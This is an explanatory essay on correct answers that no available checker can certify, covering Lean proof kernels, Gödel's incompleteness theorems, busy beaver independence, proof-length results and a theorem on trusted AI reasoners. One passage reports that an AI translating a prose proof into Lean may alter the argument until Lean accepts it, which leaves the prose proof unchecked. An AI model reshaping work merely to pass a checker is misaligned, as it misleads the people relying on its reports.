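# Correct outputs that no available checker can certify

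## What does it mean for an output to be correct when nothing can certify it?

Certifying an answer means establishing that it is correct. Most answers people rely on have passed a check, such as a proof, a test or an expert's judgement. But an answer can be correct without passing one, and for some questions no proof, test or expert now available can settle whether a given answer is right. Logicians have studied such cases since the 1930s, and AI systems that produce hundreds of results have made them common.

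In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by an internal model. About 45% of them came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published two months earlier, had Lean code for all ten results. This time the company published before the formal work was finished, and in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* it undertook to add more code as it obtained it. The notes to the collection, quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warn that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Three of the papers without code have since turned out to be wrong because of a sign error. Many of the nearly 400 others are presumably correct, but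 on the day of release no machine check could distinguish them from those three.

### Checkers, certificates and verdicts

An output is whatever a person or an AI system gives in response to a task, such as a yes or no, a theorem, a program or a diagnosis. A checker is any procedure, program or person that examines an output and accepts it, rejects it or returns no verdict. A certificate is material supplied with a claim that lets a checker establish the claim. The factors 89 and 97 are a good certificate for the claim that 8,633 is not prime, since one multiplication confirms it. A formal proof is a certificate for a theorem.

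"No verdict" is different from "reject", though the two are easy to confuse. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. That evening, Sutherland (2026) listed the checks so far in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean's own checker had accepted each of the 175,187 files that make up the proof, and two independently written programs had accepted the whole proof exported as a single file, one of them in under half an hour. A second run of Lean's checker, on the exported file, was still going. The proof was correct, and the lack of a verdict from this run was not evidence against it.

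A checker may reject a certificate even when the claim is true. On a slide by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, Lean rejects a proof that 3 is odd. A number is odd if it equals 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. The proof uses *k* = 2, which gives 5, but *k* = 1 would have proved the claim.

Two properties describe how far anyone can trust a checker. A checker is sound if it accepts only correct outputs, and complete if it accepts every correct output.

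| | The checker accepts | The checker does not accept |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is correct** | Certified | Uncertified: a false rejection if the checker rejects it, an open case if it returns no verdict |
| **The output is wrong** | False acceptance | Kept out |

A checker is sound if the bottom left cell stays empty and complete if the top right cell does. Neither property implies the other. A checker that accepts nothing is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but both are useless. Less extreme checkers can also have one property without the other. Suppose the outputs are claims that some number is prime. A checker that looks the number up in a list of the primes below 1,000 is sound but not complete, because it does not accept 1,009, which is prime. A checker that accepts 2 and every odd number above 1 is complete but not sound, because it also accepts 9.

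People who build checkers for mathematics mostly put soundness first. Rute (2025), in a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum, asked for a tool with no false acceptances and was willing for it to reject a few good proofs that it could not handle. The preference makes sense because in ordinary logic a single accepted contradiction lets a user prove anything, whereas a false rejection loses one result. It also means that a well-designed checker will leave some correct outputs in the top right cell.

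### A search that can refute but never certify

In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested, in a letter to Leonhard Euler, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can look for exceptions by checking these even numbers in order. For each number *n*, it tries every prime *p* up to *n*/2 and tests whether *n* − *p* is also prime. It finds, for example, that 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5. Each *n* takes finitely many tests, so the program always reaches an answer and goes on to the next number.

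If Goldbach's conjecture is false, the program will eventually reach an even number that is not the sum of two primes and stop. That number certifies the refutation, since anyone can repeat the finite test. If the conjecture is true, the program runs forever, because there is no last even number after which it could accept the claim. Whether the program is complete therefore depends on the claim it checks. For the output "Goldbach's conjecture is true", it is sound but incomplete, because it can only reject the claim or return no verdict. For the output "Goldbach's conjecture is false", it is sound and complete, provided that its running time is unlimited.

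A long run without an exception may raise one's confidence, but a well-known example from the same part of mathematics shows that such a pattern can still break. A standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number gives too high a figure in every case up to 10<sup>19</sup>. Mathematicians have proved that this pattern breaks near 1.4 × 10<sup>316</sup>, which no search starting from 1 would ever reach. *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* by plusbeauxjours sets out both results from the papers behind them.

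Only a proof could certify Goldbach's conjecture, because a proof covers infinitely many numbers in finitely many steps. Nobody has found one. The closest result dates from September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker statement and Lean accepted the proof, according to *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The weaker statement is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Goldbach's conjecture implies this statement, because a prime has one prime factor. The statement does not imply the conjecture, because it also allows numbers that aren't prime, such as 8 = 2 × 2 × 2.

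### How a proof assistant certifies a theorem

Lean is a proof assistant, which is software in which the user writes out every step of a proof and a machine checks it. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* starts from what may be the smallest example:

`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`

A name follows the word "theorem". The statement is between the colon and the sign `:=`, and the proof comes after that sign. Here the proof is the single command `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", which proves an equation when both sides compute to the same value. Lean computes both sides and accepts the proof because they match.

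Lean's kernel makes this final check. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes it as a small trusted component that every proof has to pass. The kernel goes through the finished proof whether it came from a person, an automatic tool or an AI system. It checks each step against fixed rules of inference and a short list of axioms, the statements that Lean assumes without proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists three standard axioms. Roughly, they allow a user to treat two statements as equal when each implies the other, to pick an element from any nonempty collection, and to treat related objects as equal after grouping them together. One command prints the axioms behind any theorem, and a gap in the proof shows up there as an extra axiom.

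Few proofs start from the axioms alone. Most build on Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems. Human experts review Mathlib, which had reached 2.5 million lines by October 2026 (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The meaning of a statement about prime numbers, for example, depends on how Mathlib defines "prime". If a concept is missing from the library, somebody has to define it before anyone can state a theorem about it.

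The kernel itself can be unsound. In July 2026, Lean's kernel and an outdated version of an independent one both accepted an invalid disproof of a famous conjecture, through two unrelated bugs that their developers have since fixed, as de Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was sceptical of storing whole proofs as certificates for a second program to recheck, because he knew of no case in which the second program had caught an error that the first let through. Lean's developers have responded with kernels that come with proofs of their own. One of these, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, assuming standard set theory is. The proof rules out false acceptances caused by mistakes in the kernel's logic, but bugs in the software that compiles and runs it could still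 cause them, which is one reason to use several kernels.

Kernels don't check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. Karazoupis (2026) illustrated this in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* with an altered version of Goldbach's conjecture. In Lean, subtraction on whole numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. Karazoupis used a subtraction of this kind in place of an exact equation, which produced a statement that the pair 3 and 3 satisfies for every even number from 6 up. The proof rightly passed six kernel checks, since the altered statement is true, but it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

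A theorem can also be certified when the written argument for it is not. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a prose proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. If the Lean version states the theorem faithfully, the theorem is then certified, but the prose proof is not and may still contain a mistake. Any claim of certification therefore has to specify which output it covers.

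Certifying Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved all the parts. The proof ran to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read in a day, yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Human readers had to understand only the statement, which was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several kernels, con-leche among them, accepted the proof.

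### Available to whom, and when

If an AI system had been asked on November 19, 2026 whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, the answer "yes" would have been correct, but no checker could have accepted it because no proof was public. Two days later the same answer had a certificate. So it makes sense to call an output uncertifiable only relative to a stated time and budget, and to the library the checker draws on.

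Whether a checker is available can depend on computing resources as much as on the date. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's last theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog tried to compile the code on his own machine and ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claim about the proof. The same code compiled on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A check that once worked can also stop working. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes running 26 of the website's own machine-checked files through a newer release of Lean. Two had to be repaired before they would compile, though the mathematics in them was as good as before.

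All these outputs were uncertifiable *now*, for somebody, and could be certified with more time, memory or labour. An output is uncertifiable *in principle* if no amount of these would let the checker certify it under its current rules. When a checker returns no verdict, we can't tell from that which kind of output it was given. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, for example, it may have a proof that someone will publish next year, or it may have no proof from the axioms mathematicians now use.

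Correct outputs go uncertified for four main reasons. First, some statements cannot be proved in a given proof system. A theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that Lean's logic, if consistent, cannot prove the formal statement of its own consistency. Second, some proofs are too long for the available checkers. De Moura reports that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to the largest Lean projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines. Third, some statements need definitions that the library lacks. Xena found that merely stating the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, took over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Fourth, some claims about the physical world have no feasible test yet. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines an AI system that detects a cancer no human can see on the scan. Graders who rely on the doctors' reading would mark the correct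 diagnosis as an error.

### Whether truth can outrun proof

Anyone who calls a mathematical statement correct even though no possible proof could establish it takes a side in an old dispute. L. E. J. Brouwer, the Dutch mathematician who founded intuitionism in the early twentieth century, held that mathematics consists of constructions people carry out in thought. On this view, a statement becomes true when someone has constructed a proof of it. Intuitionists therefore hold that nobody is yet entitled to say even that Goldbach's conjecture is either true or false, because nobody has a proof, a refutation, or a method sure to produce one or the other.

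The British philosopher Michael Dummett came to a similar position from the theory of meaning, notably in "The Philosophical Basis of Intuitionistic Logic" (1975). Dummett argued that understanding a sentence means being able to use it, and that people show this ability with a mathematical sentence by recognising a proof when they see one. If truth could lie beyond all proof, a speaker's grasp of it would make no difference to anything the speaker did, and it is hard to see how anyone could teach or learn it. In intuitionist logic, proving that a statement can never have a proof also proves that it is false, because of how intuitionists define "not". Nobody could therefore produce an example of a truth beyond all proof.

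The realist answers that Goldbach's conjecture is about numbers, and that its truth doesn't depend on what people can prove. A finite computation can decide whether any given even number is the sum of two primes. Either some even number fails this test or none does, and if none does, the search program will never stop, even if nobody can prove that it won't. The realist replies to Dummett that a speaker who has learned "prime", "sum" and "every" on cases that can be checked thereby understands the whole sentence. The intuitionist agrees that "every" is clear enough for a list that one could go through to the end, but doubts that practice with such lists fixes what the word means for an endless one.

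The dispute between realists and anti-realists matters less here than one might expect. If a statement's proof is too big for today's machines, or needs a definition that Mathlib lacks, the statement is still provable in principle, and an anti-realist who asks only for that can already call it true. Under Brouwer's stricter standard, it could not be called true until somebody had carried out the proof. The two sides disagree about statements that could never be proved by any means mathematicians would come to accept, and neither side can show that any particular statement is one of these.

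## Which true statements can no proof system certify?

Strictly speaking, there are none, because any true statement has a one-line proof in a system that takes it as an axiom. But in September 1930 Kurt Gödel announced that no single system meeting a few modest conditions can prove every true statement about whole numbers. Adding axioms lets a system prove more of them, but if it still meets those conditions, some will remain unproved.

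The first incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system *F*, meaning a set of axioms with rules of inference, that meets three conditions:

- *F* is consistent: it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- *F* is computably axiomatized: a program can decide whether any given statement is one of its axioms.
- *F* contains enough arithmetic. Seven basic axioms about counting, addition and multiplication, which logicians call Robinson arithmetic, are sufficient.

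The theorem is that the language of *F* then contains a statement that *F* can neither prove nor refute. The second theorem is that such an *F*, given slightly more arithmetic, cannot prove Con(*F*), the arithmetical statement that expresses the consistency of *F*.

All three conditions matter. An inconsistent system proves every statement. The collection of all true statements of arithmetic is consistent and complete, but no program can recognise its members, so no checker could use them as axioms. The theorem does not apply to some weaker systems, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, and so is Euclidean geometry in its usual formal version. A program can settle every question in those subjects, given enough time.

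### A statement that is true only if it has no proof

Gödel's proof begins by coding statements and proofs as numbers. A program can check whether a text is a proof in *F*, so "the number *x* codes a proof of statement number *y*" is a relation between numbers, and *F* can verify or refute each instance of it by calculation. Gödel then constructed a statement *G* for which *F* proves this equivalence:

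*G* holds if and only if no number codes a proof of *G* in *F*.

The equivalence guarantees only that *G* and the statement that *G* has no proof are true or false together. The popular description of *G* as saying of itself that it has no proof is therefore useful but imprecise.

Suppose *F* proves *G*. Then some number codes that proof, and *F* can prove this by calculation. By the equivalence, *F* also proves the negation of *G*, so it is inconsistent. Therefore, if *F* is consistent, it does not prove *G*.

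Suppose instead that *F* proves the negation of *G*, and so proves that some number codes a proof of *G*. If *F* is consistent, no number does, and *F* also proves this for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on. *F* could prove all of this and still be consistent, so Gödel had to assume that it doesn't. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different statement for which consistency alone is enough.

Since *G* has no proof in a consistent *F*, the right-hand side of the equivalence holds, and so *G* is true. *F* can carry out most of this reasoning and prove "if *F* is consistent, then *G*". If *F* could also prove its own consistency, it could prove *G*. A consistent *F* therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is the second theorem.

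*G* has the same form as Goldbach's conjecture. If either statement is false, *F* can refute it by checking a single counterexample. So a proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of the usual axioms would also show that the conjecture is true.

### The same limit from the halting problem

Alan Turing reached incompleteness in a different way in 1936, by asking whether any procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. The University of Washington's *Lecture 5* gives a short proof that none can. If a program *H* could, we could build a program *D* that reads the text of any program *P* and uses *H* to check whether *P* halts when run on its own text. If *P* halts, *D* runs *P* on that text and outputs something different from *P*'s output. If *P* doesn't halt, *D* outputs 0. *D* therefore always halts. But when *D* reads its own text, it has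 to output something different from its own output, which is impossible.

Suppose a proof system were sound and complete for claims about halting. Because the system is complete, a search through all possible proofs would eventually find one showing either that a given machine halts or that it runs forever. Because the system is sound, that conclusion would be true. As Scott Aaronson notes in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, this would solve the halting problem, so no such system exists. If a program halts, the record of its run certifies that it does. But for any sound system, there is a program that runs forever without the system having a proof that it does.

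Work that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970 turns each of these statements about computers into a question about whether a polynomial equation has solutions in whole numbers. So for any proof system that is sound about simple existence claims, there is an equation that has no such solutions, but the system cannot prove this.

### Theorems that Peano arithmetic cannot prove

Gödel's *G* is enormously long when written out, and nobody would have asked about it for its own sake. Logicians have since found statements with clearer content. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, adds the principle of induction to Robinson's axioms: if 0 has a property, and the next number has it whenever a given number does, then every number has it.

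In 1944 Reuben Goodstein used infinite ordinal numbers to prove what is now called Goodstein's theorem, that a certain kind of sequence always reaches 0, whatever number it starts from. For the sequence that starts at 4, we write 4 as 2<sup>2</sup>, change every 2 to a 3, and subtract 1, which gives 27 − 1 = 26. We then write 26 using powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4, and subtract 1 again, which gives 41. The next term is 60. The sequence keeps growing for a very long time, but it reaches 0 after more than 10<sup>121,000,000</sup> steps. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. It can prove that the sequence from any particular starting number reaches 0, but not that all of them do.

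Paris and Leo Harrington had found another example in 1977. Ramsey's theorem implies that colouring all the pairs (or triples, and so on) from a large enough set of whole numbers with a fixed number of colours always leaves some sizeable subset whose pairs all have the same colour. They added the requirement that the subset have at least as many members as its smallest number. The strengthened statement is still true, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove it.

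Mathematicians count both statements as established theorems because they have proofs in ZFC, the set theory most mathematicians use as their foundation. Only a checker restricted to Peano arithmetic is unable to certify them.

### Machines that set theory cannot follow

ZFC also leaves some true statements unproved, and busy beaver numbers show how small a computation can be and still have behaviour that ZFC cannot settle. Some Turing machines, the simple idealised computers of Turing's 1936 paper, run forever when started on a blank tape, and others halt. BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps taken by any halting machine with *n* internal states and two symbols. Anyone who knows BB(*n*) can therefore decide whether such a machine halts by running it for that many steps.

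The fifth value, BB(5), is 47,176,870, and nobody has determined BB(6). The proof for BB(5) was first formalized in the proof assistant Rocq, and contributors using Claude finished a Lean version on July 25, 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the researchers who search for these numbers.

ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(n) when n is large enough. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives 215 states as the best bound so far, reached by Vladimir Reshetnikov on October 21, 2026. The 215-state machine lists every possible proof in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. (The axiom of choice doesn't affect which machines can be proved to run forever.) If ZFC could prove the value of BB(215), it could also prove that the machine is still running after that many steps and so will never halt. ZFC would then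 prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if ZFC is consistent.

Adam Yedidia and Aaronson built the first known machine of this kind in 2016, with 7,910 states. By August 2025 the record was 432. Four improvements in ten days of October 2026 lowered it to 215. Most of them involved ChatGPT or Claude, and the last three have proofs checked in Rocq. A 192-state machine followed on November 16, but it does not improve the bound for ZFC because it searches for contradictions in New Foundations, a different and weaker set theory (theHigherGeometer 2026, on Mathstodon).

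The true threshold is somewhere from 6 to 215 states and could be close to 6. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Aaronson wondered whether he should conjecture that it is 7, 8 or 9. This is only a hunch, prompted by how large BB(6) turned out to be.

### What can still be certified

When a system cannot decide a statement, mathematicians can often prove that it cannot. The proof nearly always depends on a condition, as in "if ZFC is consistent, ZFC does not prove this". The condition is unavoidable because an inconsistent system proves every statement. An unconditional proof that ZFC fails to prove something would therefore also show that ZFC is consistent, and no proof within ZFC can do that.

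A true statement that ZFC cannot certify may have a certificate in a stronger system, such as Lean. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that ZF is consistent. The proof uses Lean's underlying logic and one assumption, that every statement is either true or false, and needs none of Lean's three standard axioms. Combined with the proof that the 215-state machine halts only if ZF is inconsistent, it lets Lean certify that the machine runs forever, which ZFC cannot do.

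The limit of what Lean can prove is known quite precisely. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) compares Lean with ZFC plus the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. The two systems prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. If the extended theory is consistent, a machine that searches it for a contradiction will run forever, but Lean cannot prove that the machine never stops.

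The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed that ZFC, if consistent, cannot refute the hypothesis, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that it cannot prove it either. Independence would imply that Goldbach's conjecture is true, but it does not imply that the continuum hypothesis is true, because no search through numbers could turn up an exception to it. Gödel believed that the hypothesis has a truth value and hoped that new axioms would reveal it. Others, including the logician Solomon Feferman, have doubted that the question is definite enough to have an answer. If they are right, an AI system that answers "the continuum hypothesis is true" has not given a correct output that no checker can certify, because the question has no correct answer. The answer "ZFC does not settle it" can be certified,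 and Jesse Han and Floris van Doorn have formalized the proof in Lean.

### Who is entitled to stronger axioms?

Anyone can make a statement provable by adding axioms, so a certificate from a stronger system is worth only as much as the reasons for trusting that system. One natural reason starts from the system already in use. Someone who accepts the axioms of *F* regards them as true, and so presumably accepts whatever follows from them. Logicians express this with a reflection principle, which has one instance for each statement *A*:

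If *F* proves *A*, then *A*.

When *A* is 0 = 1, the instance is equivalent to the consistency of *F*, so *F* cannot prove every instance. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that *F* proves the instance for *A* only when it also proves *A*. For example, Peano arithmetic cannot prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" unless it can prove the conjecture itself.

Peano arithmetic can prove more when the reflection principle is added from outside. Even if the principle is restricted to simple claims that some number exists, the combined system proves the Paris–Harrington statement. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* treats accepting some axioms as accepting their consistency too. If that is right, a person who trusts Peano arithmetic is already committed to more than it can prove, which is the argument for adding reflection.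 The philosopher Walter Dean has objected that this depends on why the person accepts the axioms. Someone may hold, for instance, that Peano arithmetic captures exactly what follows from our concept of whole number, and that anything beyond it needs a separate justification. I find no way to settle this inside either system, because what a person commits to by accepting axioms is a philosophical question first.

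Each time the step is repeated, the enlarged system has a new reflection principle that it cannot prove. Feferman showed in 1962 that continuing a version of this process far enough beyond the finite stages proves every true statement of arithmetic. But an infinitely long process needs a description, and no program can tell the legitimate descriptions from the rest.

Set theorists also judge axioms by their consequences. ZFC cannot decide whether every set in a broad class of sets of real numbers, the projective sets, has a well-defined length. Axioms asserting that some extremely large infinite sets exist imply that every projective set has one. Many set theorists find these axioms plausible, partly because they give such an orderly picture, but that orderliness is weaker support than a proof.

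### Trust as an extra axiom

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), applies Gödel's argument to AI systems. It considers systems that may answer a question or abstain, and proves that none can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time. A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, which makes it a sound checker. It is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving that problem too.

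The proof uses the task of deciding whether a program halts on every input. For an AI system *A*, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program *K* that takes two inputs: a program *P* and a record of a run of *A*. *K* checks whether the record is a genuine run in which *A* examined *P* and concluded that *P* always halts. If not, *K* stops. Otherwise, *K* runs *P* on the same two inputs and outputs something different from *P*'s output.

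If *A* is accurate, *K* always halts, because *K* runs *P* only after *A* has correctly concluded that *P* halts. This is a short proof for anyone who trusts *A*, but *A* can never reach the same conclusion. If it did, *K* could be given its own text and the record of that run, and would have to output something different from its own output. An accurate *A* can't conclude that *K* sometimes fails to halt either, because that would be false, so it has to abstain.

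Without trusting *A*, people can prove that "if *A* is accurate, then *K* always halts", and nothing in the theorem stops *A* from proving that as well. To conclude that "*K* always halts", people assume that *A* is accurate. The definition allows this assumption to rest on a proof, on testing or on a mistake, so "provably correct" here means proved from a premise that may itself have no certificate. They have in effect adopted a reflection principle for *A*, which *A* cannot safely adopt for itself.

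The theorem therefore does not show that human minds can do something machines can't. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued for that stronger conclusion from Gödel's theorem, and critics replied that humans cannot be sure their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan distance themselves from the Lucas-Penrose argument. They also acknowledge that their result is worst-case. A system that solved every other problem and abstained only on *K* would still fail the definition of human-level reasoning. Training a new version to handle *K* does not help, because the new version has its own *K*.

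Two extensions show that the result does not require unlimited running time or perfect accuracy. In the first, the question is whether a program halts within *T* steps, which one could settle by running the program long enough. A trusted, accurate system that runs for slightly less than *T* steps must abstain on some program, even though people who trust the system have a short proof of the answer. In the second, the system only has to give probabilities that are right to within 0.25, but it still abstains on some program that halts with probability at least 0.99.

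### How often incompleteness gets in the way

Feferman argued that working mathematicians rarely meet incompleteness, and questioned how natural even the best-known examples are. Much of the evidence supports him. Systems far weaker than ZFC are enough for ordinary analysis and algebra, and the 215-state machine was designed to search for a contradiction in set theory.

Harvey Friedman has spent decades looking for statements that mathematicians would find natural but that need unusually strong axioms. One of his theorems, about functions on the real numbers with fairly simple definitions, can be proved in ZFC but not in second-order arithmetic, a system strong enough for most of analysis. The 7,910-state machine relied on another of his statements, about a kind of graph, although the proof of its independence has not appeared in print. This work has shown that concrete statements can need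 strong axioms, but not yet that the problems mathematicians were already working on often do.

The record is biased, however, because mathematicians choose problems they hope to solve. An independent problem also looks just like a hard one until somebody proves it independent. The results of 2026 are useful evidence because they include problems that had gone unsolved for decades. In 2016 Yedidia built a 5,372-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, as Aaronson announced in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. For ten years nobody knew whether ZFC could prove that this machine runs forever. The proof of November 2026 settled the question, and like the other famous AI proofs of that autumn, it used only Lean's standard axioms.

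The problem of colouring the plane is similar. It asks how many colours are needed so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In 2003 Saharon Shelah and Alexander Soifer raised the possibility that the answer depends on which axioms of set theory one adopts. Gasarch (2026) reports in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that OpenAI has since proved that five colours are not enough, and that the proof has been formalized in Lean. Seven colours are known to suffice, so the only possible answers are six and seven.

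When an AI system gives a mathematical answer without a proof, it is far more often because nobody has found the proof, or because the proof is too long to write down, than because of incompleteness. Gödel observed in 1936 that some theorems with very long proofs in one system have short ones in a stronger system. If an AI system blames incompleteness, we can ask it to prove that the statement is independent.

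## How long can the shortest proof of a true statement be?

No program can calculate, for every provable statement, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. Suppose a program could take any statement and calculate a length *L* such that, if Peano arithmetic proves the statement, it has a proof of at most *L* symbols. We could then find out whether the statement is provable by checking every text up to that length. Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program can decide provability, so no program can calculate *L* either. As statements get longer, the length of their shortest proofs can grow faster than any computable function, and some quite short statements have proofs, but even the shortest is too long for anyone to write down.

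### A sentence with no short proof

The standard example adapts Gödel's statement *G*. Let *T* be Peano arithmetic, or any stronger system whose axioms a program can recognise, and assume that *T* is consistent. Let *n* be a large number, say 10<sup>100</sup>. Gödel's method yields a statement *S* for which *T* proves this equivalence:

*S* holds if and only if no text of *n* symbols or fewer is a proof of *S* in *T*.

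If such a text existed, *T* would prove both *S* and its negation, for the same reason as with *G*. A consistent system cannot do that, so no such text exists, and *S* is true.

*S* concerns only finitely many possible proofs, whereas *G* concerns infinitely many. If *T* uses 50 different symbols, there are roughly 50<sup>*n*</sup> texts to check. Each can be checked in *T* and shown not to be a proof of *S*. The record of these checks is itself a proof of *S*, so *T* does prove *S*. But because *S* is true, every proof of it, including this one, has more than *n* symbols, and the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms to write them with.

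Adding the axiom that *T* is consistent allows a short proof of *S*. The argument that *S* is true used only the consistency of *T*, and it can be carried out within *T*, so *T* can prove "if *T* is consistent, then *S*". With the new axiom, *S* follows in one more step. This proof mentions *n* but involves no search up to *n*, so its length depends on how many symbols it takes to write *n*, and 10<sup>100</sup> takes very few.

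In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) proved a version of this result in Lean. They measure a proof's size by the number that encodes it and assume slightly more than consistency.

A proof can be much shorter than an exhaustive search. One example is the statement that *T* has no proof of a contradiction with *n* symbols or fewer. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) reviews the known bounds, by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák. Under a suitable formalization, the shortest proof in *T* needs at least about *n*/(log *n*)<sup>2</sup> symbols, and a constant multiple of *n* is enough. That is far less than 50<sup>*n*</sup>, but still too long to write out when *n* is 10<sup>100</sup>. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) points out that a lower bound of this kind implies Gödel's second theorem, because if *T* could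 prove its own consistency, it could prove each of these statements in only about log *n* symbols by substituting *n* into the general one.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In a two-page paper of 1936, Gödel stated a much more general result. Peano arithmetic deals with whole numbers, second-order arithmetic also deals with sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic with sets of those sets, and so on. Gödel's theorem is that, for any of these levels and any computable function *g*, however fast it grows, some statements provable at that level have a shortest proof there of more than *g*(*k*) steps, where *k* is the number of steps needed one level up.

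Gödel never published a proof. Other logicians proved the theorem with length measured in symbols. It is harder to prove with length measured in steps, because a single step can contain a formula of any size. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for steps in the usual language of arithmetic. The paper also gave families of theorems that can all be proved within some fixed number of steps at the higher level, but not within any fixed number at the lower level.

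Adding a single axiom to *T* can have the same effect on the number of symbols. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that any statement *A* that *T* cannot prove can serve as this axiom, and Saitou and Noguchi have checked this in Lean too. With *A* as an axiom, every statement of the form "*A* or *B*" has a trivial proof. Suppose that, whenever *T* can also prove such a statement, the length of its shortest proof were at most some computable function of the length of the trivial one. We could then decide whether *T* proves "*A* or *B*" by trying every text up to that limit. But *T* proves "*A* or *B*" exactly when *T* with the negation of *A* as an axiom proves *B*. That second system is consistent because *T* doesn't prove *A*, so by Church's theorem no program can decide what it proves.

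### Boolos's curious inference

The philosopher George Boolos published a more concrete example in 1987, "A Curious Inference". Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets it out. It has five premises, which hold for all *n* and *x*:

- *f*(*n*, 1) = *s*(1)
- *f*(1, *s*(*x*)) = *s*(*s*(*f*(1, *x*)))
- *f*(*s*(*n*), *s*(*x*)) = *f*(*n*, *f*(*s*(*n*), *x*))
- *D*(1)
- If *D*(*x*), then *D*(*s*(*x*))

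The conclusion is *D*(*f*(5, 5)), where 5 is short for *s*(*s*(*s*(*s*(1)))).

If *s*(*x*) means the number after *x*, the first three premises define a function *f* that grows extremely fast. *f*(1, *x*) is 2*x*, *f*(2, *x*) is 2<sup>*x*</sup>, and *f*(3, *x*) is a tower of *x* twos, each the exponent of the one below. *f*(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and *f*(5, 5) is larger still. The last two premises are that 1 has the property *D* and that if a number has *D*, so does the next.

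So *D* must hold for *f*(5, 5). First-order logic can generalise about objects but not about their properties, so a first-order proof has to establish this more or less one number at a time. Boolos proved that every derivation of the conclusion in a standard first-order system has at least *f*(4, 4) symbols.

Second-order logic can also generalise about properties, which allows a proof of about a page. Let *N* be the smallest collection that contains 1 and contains *s*(*x*) whenever it contains *x*. Two nested inductions show that applying *f* to members of *N* always gives a member of *N*. Since 5 is in *N*, so is *f*(5, 5). By the last two premises, everything in *N* has the property *D*, so *f*(5, 5) has it too. Ketland divided the argument into fourteen lemmas, and the proof assistant Isabelle quickly verified each one.

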